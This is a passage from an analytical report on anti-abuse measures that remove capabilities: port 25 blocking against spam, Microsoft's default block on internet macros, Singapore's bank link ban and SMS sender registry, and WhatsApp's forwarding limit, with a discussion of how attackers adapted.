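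The underlying studies also vary in quality. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many evaluations were too weak to establish either. Most did not allow displaced crime to be compared with prevented crime. The Center recommends treating the percentages only as a general guide.

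Later reviews have not overturned the main finding. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) examined 43 studies of interventions in larger areas, where researchers are more likely to notice crime that moves more than a few streets. It found that displacement was not common. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed studies published up to March 2021 and noted that few evaluations look for unintended consequences.

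These results may not apply to online abuse. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *e-crime solutions and crime displacement* notes that the research had concentrated on crimes such as burglary, car theft and vandalism, and that nobody had yet measured displacement in electronic crime. The Institute was concerned that displacement might be a bigger problem in electronic crime. A burglar who gives up on one street has to travel to another and learn its risks, but someone committing fraud over a network can reach a less protected target in another country without leaving home and learn new methods from other offenders within hours.

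## Email: the blocked sending port and the disabled macro

Internet providers and Microsoft have each removed a capability to counter abuse that could quickly change its form. In the 2000s, internet providers began blocking home computers from delivering mail directly to other networks, because spammers had hijacked so many of them. In 2022, Microsoft disabled macros, small programs inside Office documents, in files from the internet. The abuse that each measure targeted then fell steeply. But spammers and malware gangs also found other methods, and it is much less clear how much of the harm returned.

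### How spammers used home computers

An email normally travels in two steps. The sender's program sends it to the sender's email provider, whose mail server then passes it to the recipient's mail server. Mail servers accept messages from each other on port 25 (a port is a numbered channel for one kind of traffic). Many internet providers used to let any customer's computer connect to any mail server on port 25, so a home PC could bypass the email provider and deliver mail directly to the recipient's server.

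Few households needed to send email directly through port 25, but doing so was very useful to spammers. They infected home PCs with malware, or found badly configured ones, and sent spam through them without the owners' knowledge. In *Managing Port 25 for Residential or Dynamic IP Space* (2005), the Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group, an industry group, put the share of spam sent through hijacked PCs at up to 80%. A year earlier, McCullagh had cited estimates of about a third in *The biggest spammer on the Net?* (2004).

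Networks receiving spam could filter it or refuse mail from blacklisted addresses. But each had to do this separately, while the network where the spam started could ignore the problem. One infected computer belonging to a customer of Comcast, an American cable company, sent a security consultant in Denver about 10,000 messages an hour. He complained almost every day for two weeks before the messages stopped.

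Blacklists could also block mail from people who had done nothing wrong. Souza and Monteiro (2017) report in an official history, *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil*, that some foreign networks refused mail from entire blocks of Brazilian addresses simply because they were Brazilian.

MAAWG argued that inaction also hurt internet providers whose customers were unknowingly sending spam from infected PCs. Those customers had slow connections and might call technical support, and one call could cost the provider as much as it earned from that customer in a month. Other networks might also blacklist the entire provider.

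### What the block took away

MAAWG recommended that internet providers block home customers' outgoing connections on port 25. Customers would instead send mail through their email provider on port 587, after logging in with a password. They could still use any email provider, and internet providers could make exceptions for responsible customers who ran their own mail servers. This was a partial removal in which most people lost only the ability to deliver mail directly and anonymously, which they had never knowingly used.

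The block also made detection easier, because a customer's mail now had to pass through a server that could identify the sender and count the messages. John Levine, who co-chaired an anti-spam research group, gave McCullagh the example of a grandmother who usually sends six messages a day and suddenly tries to send 10,000.

### Comcast blocked only the suspects

In May 2004 a Comcast engineer told a meeting that his company was the biggest spammer on the internet. Its customers sent about 800 million messages a day, but only 100 million went through Comcast's own mail servers. Nearly all of the other 700 million were spam.

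According to McCullagh, Comcast's engineers wanted to act more aggressively, but its marketing department rejected a full block on port 25 because it would cost about $58 million. That included $9 for each call from a customer who needed help changing their email settings. Comcast had about 6 million high-speed customers, so $58 million would have paid for a call from every one. Either the block had other large costs or the estimate was very pessimistic.

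Comcast instead looked for computers that appeared to be sending spam and blocked port 25 only for those customers, by changing the settings on their modems. This still relied on detection, but a mistaken block did little harm because most customers sent their mail through Comcast's servers and would not notice it. Anyone who did could call to complain.

Comcast said that spam had fallen by 20% in a week, according to *Comcast Gets Tough on Spam*, WeakGeek's Slashdot summary of a Washington Post article. Techdirt's *Comcast's Port Blocking Starting To Work* (2004) reported that the reduction had reached 35% after about a month. Outside estimates of Comcast's traffic seemed to confirm this, according to Dozix007's *Comcast Port 25 Blocks Result In Less Spam* (2004). If the engineer's figures were right, though, a 35% cut still left some 450 million spam messages a day.

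Other network specialists had mixed views. Haskins, writing in a magazine for system administrators, praised Comcast for a bold step but said that blocking the port for everyone could cause endless headaches. In *SMTP Port Blocking*, Levine (2005) was not "overly impressed" with the results but thought them better than nothing. In *Port 25*, Rand (2005) told a mailing list for network operators that the Comcast markets without port 25 blocking emitted more spam than those with it. That is some evidence that blocking helped, although the markets may have differed in other ways.

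### Brazil blocked almost everyone

Brazil went further and blocked the port across its home and mobile networks. The work began in 2005 under CGI.br, a committee of government, business, academic and civil-society members that coordinates the country's internet policy.

CGI.br's security team first had to convince phone companies that the problem was real. It set up ten computers to look like vulnerable home PCs, on ordinary broadband lines in volunteers' homes. Over 466 days, spammers tried to send about 525 million messages through them. Most of this spam came from Taiwan and China, and hardly any came from Brazil. The spammers used so much of the volunteers' upload capacity that the team struggled to retrieve its own data.

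The experiment also showed which port to block. Some phone companies wanted to block the ports spammers used to get into home computers, but the team had found that spammers used many of these and that malware could get in by other routes. However they got in, spammers had to send mail out through port 25 to reach the recipient's mail server. Blocking that port was therefore more effective than trying to block every way in.

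The order of the changes also mattered. Phone companies controlled the connections, but other firms provided much of the email and often still used port 25 to accept outgoing mail from their customers. If the phone companies had blocked the port first, many people would have been unable to send mail. The two groups agreed that email providers would move at least 90% of their users to port 587, and that phone companies would then block port 25. The deadline was March 2013.

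Phone companies also worried about lawsuits from customers. The telecommunications regulator signed the agreement, and the Ministry of Justice's consumer protection department issued a note in support. The department judged that the number of people who might be harmed was tiny compared with the number who would benefit. Anyone with a legitimate need for port 25 was entitled to have it reopened.

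CGI.br tracked the results on the Composite Blocking List, a blacklist of addresses that had sent spam in the previous ten days. In 2009 Brazil ranked first, with more than a million addresses, or 17% of the list. By April 2013 it ranked 18th, with fewer than 110,000, or 2%, according to CGI.br's *Brazil no longer in the list of top 10 countries*. In October 2013, *Port 25 Management in Brazil* (Faulhaber and Hoepers, 2013) put it 25th.

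The fall is striking, but the list counts addresses rather than messages. A PC drops off the list once it can no longer deliver spam directly, even if it is still infected. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the block, because they compare 2013 with a year long before the block began.

The figures suggest that Brazil's fall was not part of a worldwide one. The two percentages imply that the whole list held about 5.9 million addresses in 2009 and about 5.5 million in 2013. If so, addresses in other countries increased by roughly half a million while Brazil's fell by about 900,000, as we would expect if spammers had moved to foreign computers. But the 2% is rounded, and the true total for 2013 could have been anywhere from about 4.4 million to 7.3 million, so the data cannot show whether spammers moved abroad.

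### People who ran their own mail servers

Blocking port 25 mainly hurt skilled users. Datamation's *Spam Wars* described people who bought broadband and email from different companies and could usually get around a block by switching to port 587. Hobbyists with mail servers at home had a harder time, because a server needs port 25 to deliver mail to other servers.

Small businesses could have the same problem. Spam Resource's *Is there a war on small mail servers?* (2011) discusses a complaint from someone whose company ran its own mail server, but whose two internet providers, Comcast and Verizon, both blocked outgoing port 25. When the company sent its mail through an outside service instead, it got caught up in blacklisting aimed at others. Spam Resource replied that everyone who runs a mail server faces such issues, and that this is perhaps why specialist email services are so popular.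 That may be true, but the company still lost a choice it valued.

The block also became a political precedent in Brazil, where Congress was debating a law on net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. At a 2012 hearing, the phone companies' trade association cited port 25 as an example of reasonable blocking and argued for changes to the bill that would also have allowed cheaper, limited broadband plans. Most of the people Souza and Monteiro interviewed considered the block a justified exception to neutrality, but some participants in the wider debate feared that ever broader exceptions would make the principle meaningless.

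### The spammers' next routes

By early 2005, spammers had software that made hijacked PCs send spam through their own internet providers' mail servers. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists, said that AOL now received more than 90% of its incoming spam from other providers' mail servers. Ilett (2005) reported warnings that spam was about to soar. *Experts Clarify ISP Spam Threat* quotes an executive at an email security company who said the method worked because nobody would blacklist a large provider's mail servers and lose so much ordinary email. Spamhaus' founder, however, played down the early reports.

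Blacklists probably did as much as port blocking to cause this change, since many home networks still had port 25 open. The spam that moved was easier to detect because it now passed through servers run by the infected customer's own provider, which could see who was sending it and limit the number of messages. The provider also had more reason to pay for detection. In the discussion Rand took part in, operators already accepted that malware could get around port blocking, and they recommended passwords and sending limits as the next step.

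Port 25 abuse has since returned. Spamhaus' *Don't allow your network to pollute the internet* describes the problem as "bigger than ever" and attributes it to malware running on smartphones and other connected devices. Many networks now place large numbers of customers behind a shared address, and some have left outgoing port 25 open. Spamhaus names AT&T, Virgin Media and Vodafone's German network among those affected. Spamhaus doesn't publish volumes, and it has long campaigned for blocking. Still, spammers would have little reason to return to port 25 if their other routes worked just as well, so the earlier blocks had probably hindered them.

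### Macros and the "Enable content" button

Office macros were harder to remove because many businesses depended on them. A macro automates work in a document, for example by collecting figures from several spreadsheets into a report. Most are written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), but some older Excel files use a different kind called XL4. A macro can also download a program and run it, which makes it a convenient way to install malware.

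Ducklin (2022), in *That didn't last!*, traces the problem to 1995, when the first macro virus appeared. Early macros could run as soon as someone opened a document, copy themselves into every other document on the computer and email themselves to the owner's contacts. Microsoft gradually made it harder for macros to spread this way. Criminals then prepared each malicious document themselves and sent it directly to victims.

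Antivirus scanners stopped many of these documents, but many others got through. The security company Netskope reported in February 2022 that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked. Another security company, Expel, found that 82% of the "pre-ransomware" incidents it handled in early 2022 began with macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022). Neither figure shows what share of malicious documents the scanners caught, because the first covers only files that were blocked and the second covers only attacks that had got further. Scanning is also difficult because criminals can keep rewriting a document and legitimate macros can download files too.

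Office's other defence was to open documents with macros switched off and show a warning banner with an "Enable content" button. This left recipients to detect malicious macros, though they usually knew less about macros than the criminals did. Ducklin describes documents that gave a believable reason for pressing the button and included an arrow pointing to it.

### The Mark of the Web

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. Company administrators could already turn on this block, but now it would apply to everyone who had not chosen otherwise.

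The block relies on a tag called the Mark of the Web, which Windows adds to files from untrusted places, such as browser downloads and email attachments. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office allows macros in a tagged file if the file is in a folder the user or company has marked as trusted, or if a trusted publisher has digitally signed the macros. Otherwise, it follows any rule the company has set. It also allows macros in files for which the user had pressed "Enable content" before the change. In all other cases, it blocks the macros and shows a banner with no button to enable them.

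Someone who needs the macro can still open the file's properties in Windows and tick a box marked "Unblock", so the measure only partly removes the capability. It also applies only to Office on Windows, not on Macs, phones or the web.

#### Three weeks of second thoughts

Microsoft withdrew the block in early July 2022, after it had begun to reach ordinary users. The company cited "user feedback" and said the withdrawal was temporary. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Rescinds Decision To Block Office Macros* reported that some users could not find the "Unblock" box and so could not run their macros, while some administrators thought the change would be very difficult for their staff. Ducklin concluded that many companies relied on macros from outside and were not yet ready to change how they worked.

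The rollout resumed on 27 July, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reported. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* (2022) compared the old and new instructions for administrators and found that the new ones were about a thousand words longer, mostly because of a table of ways to unblock files that people trusted.

The withdrawal is good evidence that the block did real harm to legitimate users, though it doesn't show how much. A few complaints would hardly have led Microsoft to interrupt a security measure it had just promoted. Much of the harm seems to have been temporary, since Microsoft kept the block and mainly gave people better instructions for getting around it. A finance department that receives spreadsheets with macros every week could set up a trusted folder once. Someone who got such a file once a year,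 and had no IT department to ask, might have found it harder.

### What Proofpoint counted

The best-known figures on what attackers did next come from Proofpoint, which sells email security and so has a commercial interest in new threats. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) compares October 2021, when Microsoft announced restrictions on XL4 macros, with June 2022. Campaigns that used either kind of macro fell by about 66%. Campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%, and those that used shortcuts rose by 1,675%.

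In 2022, Windows put the Mark of the Web on a container file, such as a ZIP archive or an ISO disk image, but not necessarily on the files inside it, so an attacker's document could still show the old "Enable content" button after the victim took it out. Attackers could also use a container to deliver malware that didn't need a macro, often with a shortcut (LNK) file that started the malware when the victim clicked it.

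The percentages are hard to interpret without the number of campaigns. Computer Weekly gives counts for VBA macros, and readers can estimate the counts for shortcut files from the percentage.

| Campaigns that used | October 2021 | June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | just under 70 | just over 21 | about −70% |
| Shortcut files | perhaps 4 | perhaps 71 | +1,675% |

An increase of 1,675% could be a rise from 4 to 71, the smallest whole numbers that fit, or from 8 to 142. Either way, the percentage is so large mainly because shortcut files were rare at the start. October 2021 seems to have been a fairly normal month for macros, since Vumetric's *No more macros?* (2023) reports more than 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 60 a month.

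The number of campaigns added by the increase of nearly 175% for container and shortcut files together also depends on the starting number. VBA campaigns fell by about 49 a month, and the added container and shortcut campaigns would exceed that drop only if there had been more than about 28 such campaigns in October 2021. Even a rise in the total number of campaigns would not prove that the block had backfired. A campaign can be a handful of emails or a huge mailing, and Proofpoint counted only campaigns that its researchers had analysed by hand, not infections or financial losses. If two new campaigns replaced each old one, total harm would still fall as long as each new campaign did less than half as much harm.

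The dates are also a problem. Microsoft began testing the VBA block with preview users in April 2022, but the lasting rollout started only on 27 July, after Proofpoint's period had ended. Most of the change therefore came before the block could have stopped many attacks. Attackers may well have been preparing for it, as a Proofpoint executive said in *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action* (Mello, 2022). In the same article, a specialist at Red Canary, another security company, said that attackers had been diversifying for years and that several factors were probably responsible.

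### From disk images to stolen passwords

Later evidence shows more clearly that macros themselves had lost their value to attackers. IBM (2024), which also sells security services, found that spam with malicious VBA documents fell by 93% in 2023 and almost disappeared after March. Computer Weekly (2023) reported that Proofpoint had also barely seen macros in that year's campaigns.

Several of the replacements didn't last long either. HTML smuggling, in which a web page attached to an email assembles malware on the victim's computer, rose sharply from June 2022, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IBM saw it fall by 96% in 2023 and thought better detection was the reason. In early 2023 several gangs hid malware in files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Their campaigns largely stopped after March, and Microsoft blocked dangerous file types inside OneNote documents in April. Disk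 images shrank to a few per cent of the malicious containers IBM saw. They were easy to recognise as suspicious because people rarely email them for legitimate reasons.

Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reported in 2023 that attackers were still experimenting and had not settled on one reliable method. That probably made their work more expensive, because a gang that could use the same macro trick for months before 2022 now had to keep developing new ones. The larger gangs could afford this, and smaller ones tended to copy them within weeks or months.

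Many attackers then turned to links and PDF attachments. According to IBM, they did so because defenders cannot block all emails with links or PDFs, which legitimate senders use constantly. In the decision rule's terms, removal would destroy a small share of legitimate value for disk images, a larger share for macros and an enormous share for links. Each successful removal pushed attackers towards features whose removal would do more harm to legitimate users, until defenders had to go back to detecting misuse.

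Other attackers used ClickFix, in which a fake error message or security check persuades people to run a malicious command on their own computers. By 2025 Microsoft had found that this was the most common way into a victim's system. SC Media (2025) reports that AI contributed to its rise, and that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written phishing emails, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. Like the old macro trick, ClickFix depends on the attacker's instructions to the victim, but it needs no attachment, so the Mark of the Web on Office documents does not affect it.

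By 2026 most malicious email was designed to steal passwords. Credential theft rose from 89% of email phishing attacks in January to 94% in March, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that between April and June only 4% to 6% of malicious attachments and similar payloads delivered traditional malware. Malware's share could fall simply because password theft had grown, even if the amount of malware had not fallen. Microsoft also saw malicious calls on Teams, its workplace chat program, reach nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Too much else had changed by then to attribute this growth to the macro block.

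Not all email abuse comes back quickly after a disruption. In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. Phishing linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June, and no single replacement of similar size appeared. Microsoft acted against particular criminals and left honest users' features alone. However, Tycoon2FA had accounted for only a small part of all phishing, and Microsoft still detected 2.4 billion phishing emails that June.

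These figures show which methods attackers used, but not how much, if at all, the macro block reduced infections or victims' financial losses overall. Microsoft may have been able to measure this, because its business customers received the block at different times, some in October 2022 and others in January 2023. It could have compared infections in the two groups during the months when only one had the block.

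## Text messages: banned links and registered sender names

Links are too useful to remove from email altogether, but a company can stop sending them. In January 2022, after criminals used forged bank texts to steal from hundreds of people, Singapore's banks agreed to remove clickable links from their emails and texts to retail customers. A year later, Singapore also restricted which organisations could send texts that show a name as the sender. Text scams became much rarer, but total losses from scams rose sharply in 2024.

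### The attack on OCBC's customers

Texts from businesses often show a sender name instead of a number. In 2021 Singapore's networks did not reliably check whether a sender was entitled to the name it used. Phones group texts by displayed sender, so a criminal using the name of OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, could make a fake text appear directly beneath the bank's real ones.

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Text Messages Targeting OCBC Bank Customers* (2021), the text claimed there was a problem with the customer's account and gave a link for fixing it. The link led to a fake bank website, and customers who entered their login details and one-time PINs there gave the criminals control of their accounts.

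The attack grew quickly. OCBC (2021) counted 26 victims between 8 and 17 December, then 186 over the three days from 24 to 26 December. The final count from OCBC (2022) was 790 victims and S$13.7 million, or about S$17,300 each. (A Singapore dollar is worth about 78 US cents.)

OCBC issued its first public warning on 23 December, but about 80% of the money was lost between that day and 30 December. Some customers may have missed the warning during the holidays, and those who saw it still had to recognise a fake text in a thread they had good reason to trust. OCBC said its extra measures after the first wave had protected more than 200 other customers.

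OCBC repaid every victim as a gesture of goodwill and admitted that its customer service had fallen short. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, later made the bank hold about S$330 million in extra capital because the bank had responded poorly, according to Finextra's *OCBC capital limits raised over flawed response to SMS phishing scams*. Although the requirement was not a fine, it made responding slowly to fraud expensive.

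### Links, names and filters

On 19 January 2022, MAS and the banks' trade association, ABS, announced that banks would remove clickable links from texts and emails to retail customers within two weeks (MAS and ABS, 2022). DBS, another large bank, went further and limited its texts to essential ones, such as security notifications and one-time passwords (DBS, 2022).

The ban stopped banks from putting links in texts, so any link in a text that appeared to come from a bank was now a sign of fraud. Customers no longer had to judge whether a web address looked right. But criminals could still send links, so the ban protected only customers who knew about it and remembered it when an alarming message arrived.

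Registration dealt with the forged sender name. Singapore had started a pilot registry of sender names in August 2021, four months before the attack, and brought the full version forward to March 2022, according to Global Compliance News (2022). Organisations could register their names to stop others from using them, but did not have to. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's telecommunications regulator, then announced in *Full SMS Sender ID Registration is to be required by January 2023* (2022) that registration would become compulsory.

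From 31 January 2023, networks replaced every unregistered sender name with "Likely-SCAM". This removed the capability only partially, because registered organisations could still text under their own names.

Mobile operators also used detection. They had blocked known scam texts and links since 2019, and the three main operators began automatically scanning texts for malicious links at the end of October 2022.

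Scammers can now use AI to write fluent texts in any language. This could help them get past a filter that looks for clumsy wording, but it does not help them register a sender name or make a link from a bank look normal. The police sort scams by type and by how the scammer made contact, so their figures do not show how many scam texts AI wrote or whether those texts worked better.

### Scams by text became rare

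IMDA reported that text-message scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, and linked this to the registry. However, the starting quarter included the OCBC attack, and the banks had begun removing links before the registry opened in March.

Without the OCBC cases, the fall was roughly between a quarter and a half. Police recorded 13,576 scams of all kinds in the first half of 2022. If half of them occurred in the second quarter and, as IMDA says, 8% of those began with a text, there were about 540 text scams that quarter. A 64% fall implies about 1,500 in the last quarter of 2021. As many as 790 of those were OCBC cases, or perhaps only 469 if the police counted the later reports in January.

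After registration became compulsory, text scams fell by 70% in three months, according to IMDA. Filtering had started only three months earlier, so registration may not have caused the whole drop.

The longer record is more convincing. Texts accounted for 10% of scam reports in 2021, or about 2,400 cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* puts the 2025 number at 450, about 1% of all cases. Text scams therefore fell by roughly 80% while scams as a whole increased by more than half.

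| Period | Scam cases, all kinds | Scam losses, all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,933 | S$632.0 million |
| 2022 | 31,728 | S$660.7 million |
| 2023 | 46,563 | S$651.8 million |
| 2024 | 51,501 | S$1,112.4 million |
| 2025 | 37,308 | S$913.1 million |
| First half of 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million |

Scammers switching from texts to other channels cannot explain most of the rise in scams up to 2024. There were about 27,600 more scams in 2024 than in 2021, so even if all 2,400 text scams had moved, they would account for less than a tenth of the increase.

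Forged bank texts were also a small part of the problem. In 2025, investment scams cost victims S$336.2 million, and all types of phishing together cost S$39.9 million. In about 82% of cases that year, scammers deceived victims into making the transfers themselves. A sender registry does little to protect people who have been talking to a fake investment adviser for weeks.

Scammers still use texts, however. Operators blocked around 40 million potential scam texts in 2025. Without the filters, registration and the link ban might have looked much less successful, since a scammer can still text from an ordinary phone number. Police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines that year, over twice as many as in 2024. In February 2026, IMDA limited each person to ten monthly-contract SIM cards.

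### Globe's block in the Philippines

From 2022, the Philippine mobile operator Globe blocked texts from one person to another if they contained a link. This restricted its ordinary customers, whereas Singapore's banks had removed links only from their own messages.

Globe's version stops a harmful link even if the recipient has never heard of the rule. It is also simple to enforce, because a network can recognise a web address without deciding whether the page is malicious. But people could no longer text each other links to a map, a news story or a job advertisement. Those with a smartphone and a data connection could use a messaging app instead, so the loss fell mainly on people who had only ordinary texting.

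Neither approach stops texts that bypass the operator. Baluis (2026), in *Inside SMS Spoofing*, reports that criminals in the Philippines now use portable fake phone masts to place forged messages in genuine threads, like the messages that deceived OCBC's customers.

### Honest texts marked "Likely-SCAM"

Registration was harder on small and foreign senders than on banks. Only 198 organisations had registered when IMDA announced the compulsory scheme in October 2022. By January 2023, more than 1,200 had registered over 2,600 names, according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023). By December, nearly 4,000 organisations had registered.

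About 2,800 organisations therefore registered around or after the time the label took effect. Some may have been new to texting, but many were probably honest businesses whose messages had been arriving under the name "Likely-SCAM". Their appointment reminders and delivery notices could have appeared in the same thread as real scams.

Senders also had to use a texting provider that held an IMDA licence and took part in the registry, according to the Singapore news site Mothership (2023). Commsrisk, which covers the telecoms industry, notes that foreign businesses had to register too. A hotel abroad with few Singaporean guests might reasonably have decided that complying wasn't worth the effort.

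The government recognises that legitimate messages also get the label. ScamShield's *Why am I still receiving SMS from "Likely-SCAM" Sender ID?*, a help page for the official anti-scam app, explains that the app does not mark these texts as scams because they could be legitimate. IMDA had intended to block unregistered names after about six months, which would have avoided confusing recipients but cut off legitimate senders who still had not registered. Its summary of anti-scam measures from around the end of 2023 still describes labelling.

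Larger businesses had more to gain from compulsory registration. The Singapore Business Federation and the European Chamber of Commerce both supported it, arguing that customers needed to be able to trust texts from companies. Registration also keeps others from using a bank's or retailer's name, which offsets some of the scheme's cost to that business.

All Singapore's operators now let customers block texts from abroad. By early 2026, more than 270,000 had done so, and over 1.1 million had blocked calls from abroad. This removes the capability only for customers who opt in, so people with relatives overseas can still receive their calls and texts.

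### Scammers on iMessage

The operators' filters and the sender registry do not cover Apple's iMessage or the internet chats in Google Messages, because these messages travel over the internet through Apple's or Google's systems. They look much like ordinary texts, and an iPhone shows both in the same app.

Few text scammers seem to have moved to Apple's and Google's messaging services by 2025. Police recorded 9,355 scams that year in which the scammer first made contact through a messaging platform. WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger accounted for nearly 96% of these, which leaves about 400 for all other services, including Apple's and Google's. By comparison, annual text scams had fallen by almost 2,000 since 2021. Some text scammers may have switched to WhatsApp or Telegram, but scams on both services fell by about a third or more in 2025.

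On 24 November 2025 the police nevertheless ordered Apple and Google to introduce safeguards against forged names in these apps by the end of the month, according to Marketing-Interactive's *SG orders Apple and Google to roll out anti-spoofing fixes*. The companies had to either stop accounts and group chats from using names that imitated government agencies or "gov.sg", the name agencies use to send texts, or filter out messages from such accounts, as Nguyen (2025) reports in *Singapore wants Apple, Google to block government impersonation scam messages on devices*.

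The police list these orders among the reasons scams fell in the first half of 2026. The evidence for this is weak, because scams had already fallen by 28% in 2025 and the orders came only at the end of that year. Losses to people posing as officials fell by 32% in the first half of 2026, but 94% of those cases involved phone calls (Chua, 2026, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*). Rules about names in messaging apps could not have prevented many of them.

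That summer, scammers posing as courier companies used iMessage to tell people that a parcel had failed to arrive and ask for a small fee. Police received at least 251 reports between 24 June and 5 August 2026, with losses of more than S$1.2 million, according to AsiaOne's *Over $1.2m lost in courier phishing scams* (2026). At that rate there would be about 2,200 cases in a year, nearly as many as all the text scams of 2021.

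Apple already had a defence like the Integrity Institute's affinity filter. A link from an unknown sender does not work until the recipient has interacted with the sender. AsiaOne's *Apple iMessage courier phishing scams* (2026) explains that scammers got around this by asking people to reply "Y" or "1", which made the link clickable.

Losses reached about S$2.2 million by 20 August. Police had disrupted more than 30,000 iMessage accounts between June and that date, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Exploitation Of Apple Imessage By Scammers* (2026). Many of the scammers wrote from foreign numbers or email addresses made of random characters, so new accounts were evidently easy to get.

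The campaign seems to have shrunk since. AsiaOne's *Police warn of iMessage delivery phishing scams after victims lose over $31k* (2026) reports losses of S$31,000 in the two weeks to 14 November, compared with a rise of about S$1 million over two weeks in August. Late reports of earlier cases may have inflated the August figure.

Singapore has continued to remove features that help scammers. Banks have phased out texted one-time passwords for card payments when the customer can approve the payment in an app. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that banks also dropped nicknames from PayNow, the country's instant payment service, in June 2026 because scammers had used them to pose as other people or organisations. Removing texted passwords has limits, since many victims of the courier scam approved the fraudulent payments in their banking apps.

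AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026) reports new rules for seven messaging and calling services, including iMessage, WhatsApp and Google Messages. By 31 January 2027, the services must ask for users' consent before unknown contacts can add them to groups, and let users filter or block messages and calls from strangers. A proposed law would raise the maximum penalty for breaking the rules to S$10 million, according to Xinhua's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms* (2026). These measures mostly remove only part of strangers' ability to reach users, and a person who never turns on an optional filter remains as easy to reach as before.

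### Fake phone masts in cars

Other scammers kept using ordinary texts but bypassed the operators with "SMS blasters", portable radio devices that imitate a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to the device, which sends them texts directly under whatever name the scammer chooses. These messages never pass through an operator's network, so the operator cannot check the name against the registry, scan the text or block a link.

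Alkhatib (2026), in *Man who drove around S’pore with ‘blaster device’*, describes Ong Kak Seng, a Malaysian with large debts to unlicensed moneylenders. An acquaintance promised him about S$311 a day to drive a blaster through crowded parts of Singapore. He did this for 10 to 12 hours a day from 13 October to 18 November 2025, when police arrested him. More than 31,000 phones came within range, and the device sent over 10,500 messages that directed people to a fake WhatsApp login page.

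Only one person reported a loss, of just over S$1,800. At the promised rate, the driver's wages would have come to about S$11,500. The gang may also have made money through stolen WhatsApp accounts, which let scammers ask the owners' friends for money. Police recorded 391 scams of that kind in the first half of 2026 but have not linked them to blasters.

A blaster is a poor replacement for the method used against OCBC's customers. Ong's device sent fewer than 300 messages a day, needed a driver and a car, and exposed someone to arrest by the local police. The people who had designed the fake website took much less risk. In September 2026 a court sentenced Ong to a year and nine months in prison.

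The method has nevertheless spread to countries with quite different rules. In August 2026, Malaysian authorities arrested a 65-year-old man on suspicion of carrying a fake mast in his vehicle, in an operation against scam texts aimed at travellers crossing the border with Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian authorities stop SMS phishing scam targeting Singapore-JB travellers* (2026). Blasters are attractive wherever they let a scammer avoid an operator's filters or borrow a trusted name, so they are not simply a response to Singapore's registry.

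Operators can still detect a blaster by the disturbance it causes. Gondola's *Bűnözés a kibertérben* (2026) recounts Hungary's first case, in which a man in a moving car sent texts about traffic offences under the name of the police. A mobile operator noticed network faults that moved around and had no ordinary technical cause. It passed the data to investigators on 17 July. Between 13 and 22 July it recorded 88,235 network events linked to the blaster. One phone could cause several events, so the number of people who received a text was probably lower.

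## WhatsApp: the limit on forwarding

Singapore's phone operators could scan texts for malicious links because they could read the texts passing through their networks. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, so when false rumours on the app led to killings in India in 2018, it limited how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. Forwarding fell, and a simulation suggests that such limits slow rumours a good deal. It is much less clear whether they prevented any violence.

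### Why WhatsApp could not look for rumours

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company's servers cannot read the messages they pass on. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) explain in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* that this makes it virtually impossible to build a system that spots false messages in transit. To scan messages centrally, WhatsApp would have had to weaken everyone's privacy.

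The company could still look for suspicious behaviour. In answers published in 2024 by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, WhatsApp said it banned more than 8 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. Such bans help against spammers, but many people who pass on a rumour believe it, and they use their accounts like anyone else.

Some detection of content might be possible without breaking encryption. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proposed a system to flag items that fact-checkers had already debunked. The system would miss a new rumour about strangers in a particular district, and its overall recall would probably be low. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,391 widely forwarded messages donated by volunteers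 in India, Indonesia and Colombia, and found 275 pieces of misinformation. Fact-checkers had already dealt with 97 of these, or about 35%.

### The killings in India

On 1 July 2018, five men from a nomadic tribe got off a bus in the village of Rainpada, in western India, and spoke to a girl. People at the Sunday market took them for child kidnappers, dragged them to the village council office and beat them to death, according to BOOM's *Dhule Lynching Takes Death Toll Due To Fake News To 23*. Videos warning of organ harvesters had been circulating on WhatsApp. One actually showed children killed in a nerve-gas attack in Syria, DW's *Lynchings fueled by WhatsApp rumors sweep India* reported.

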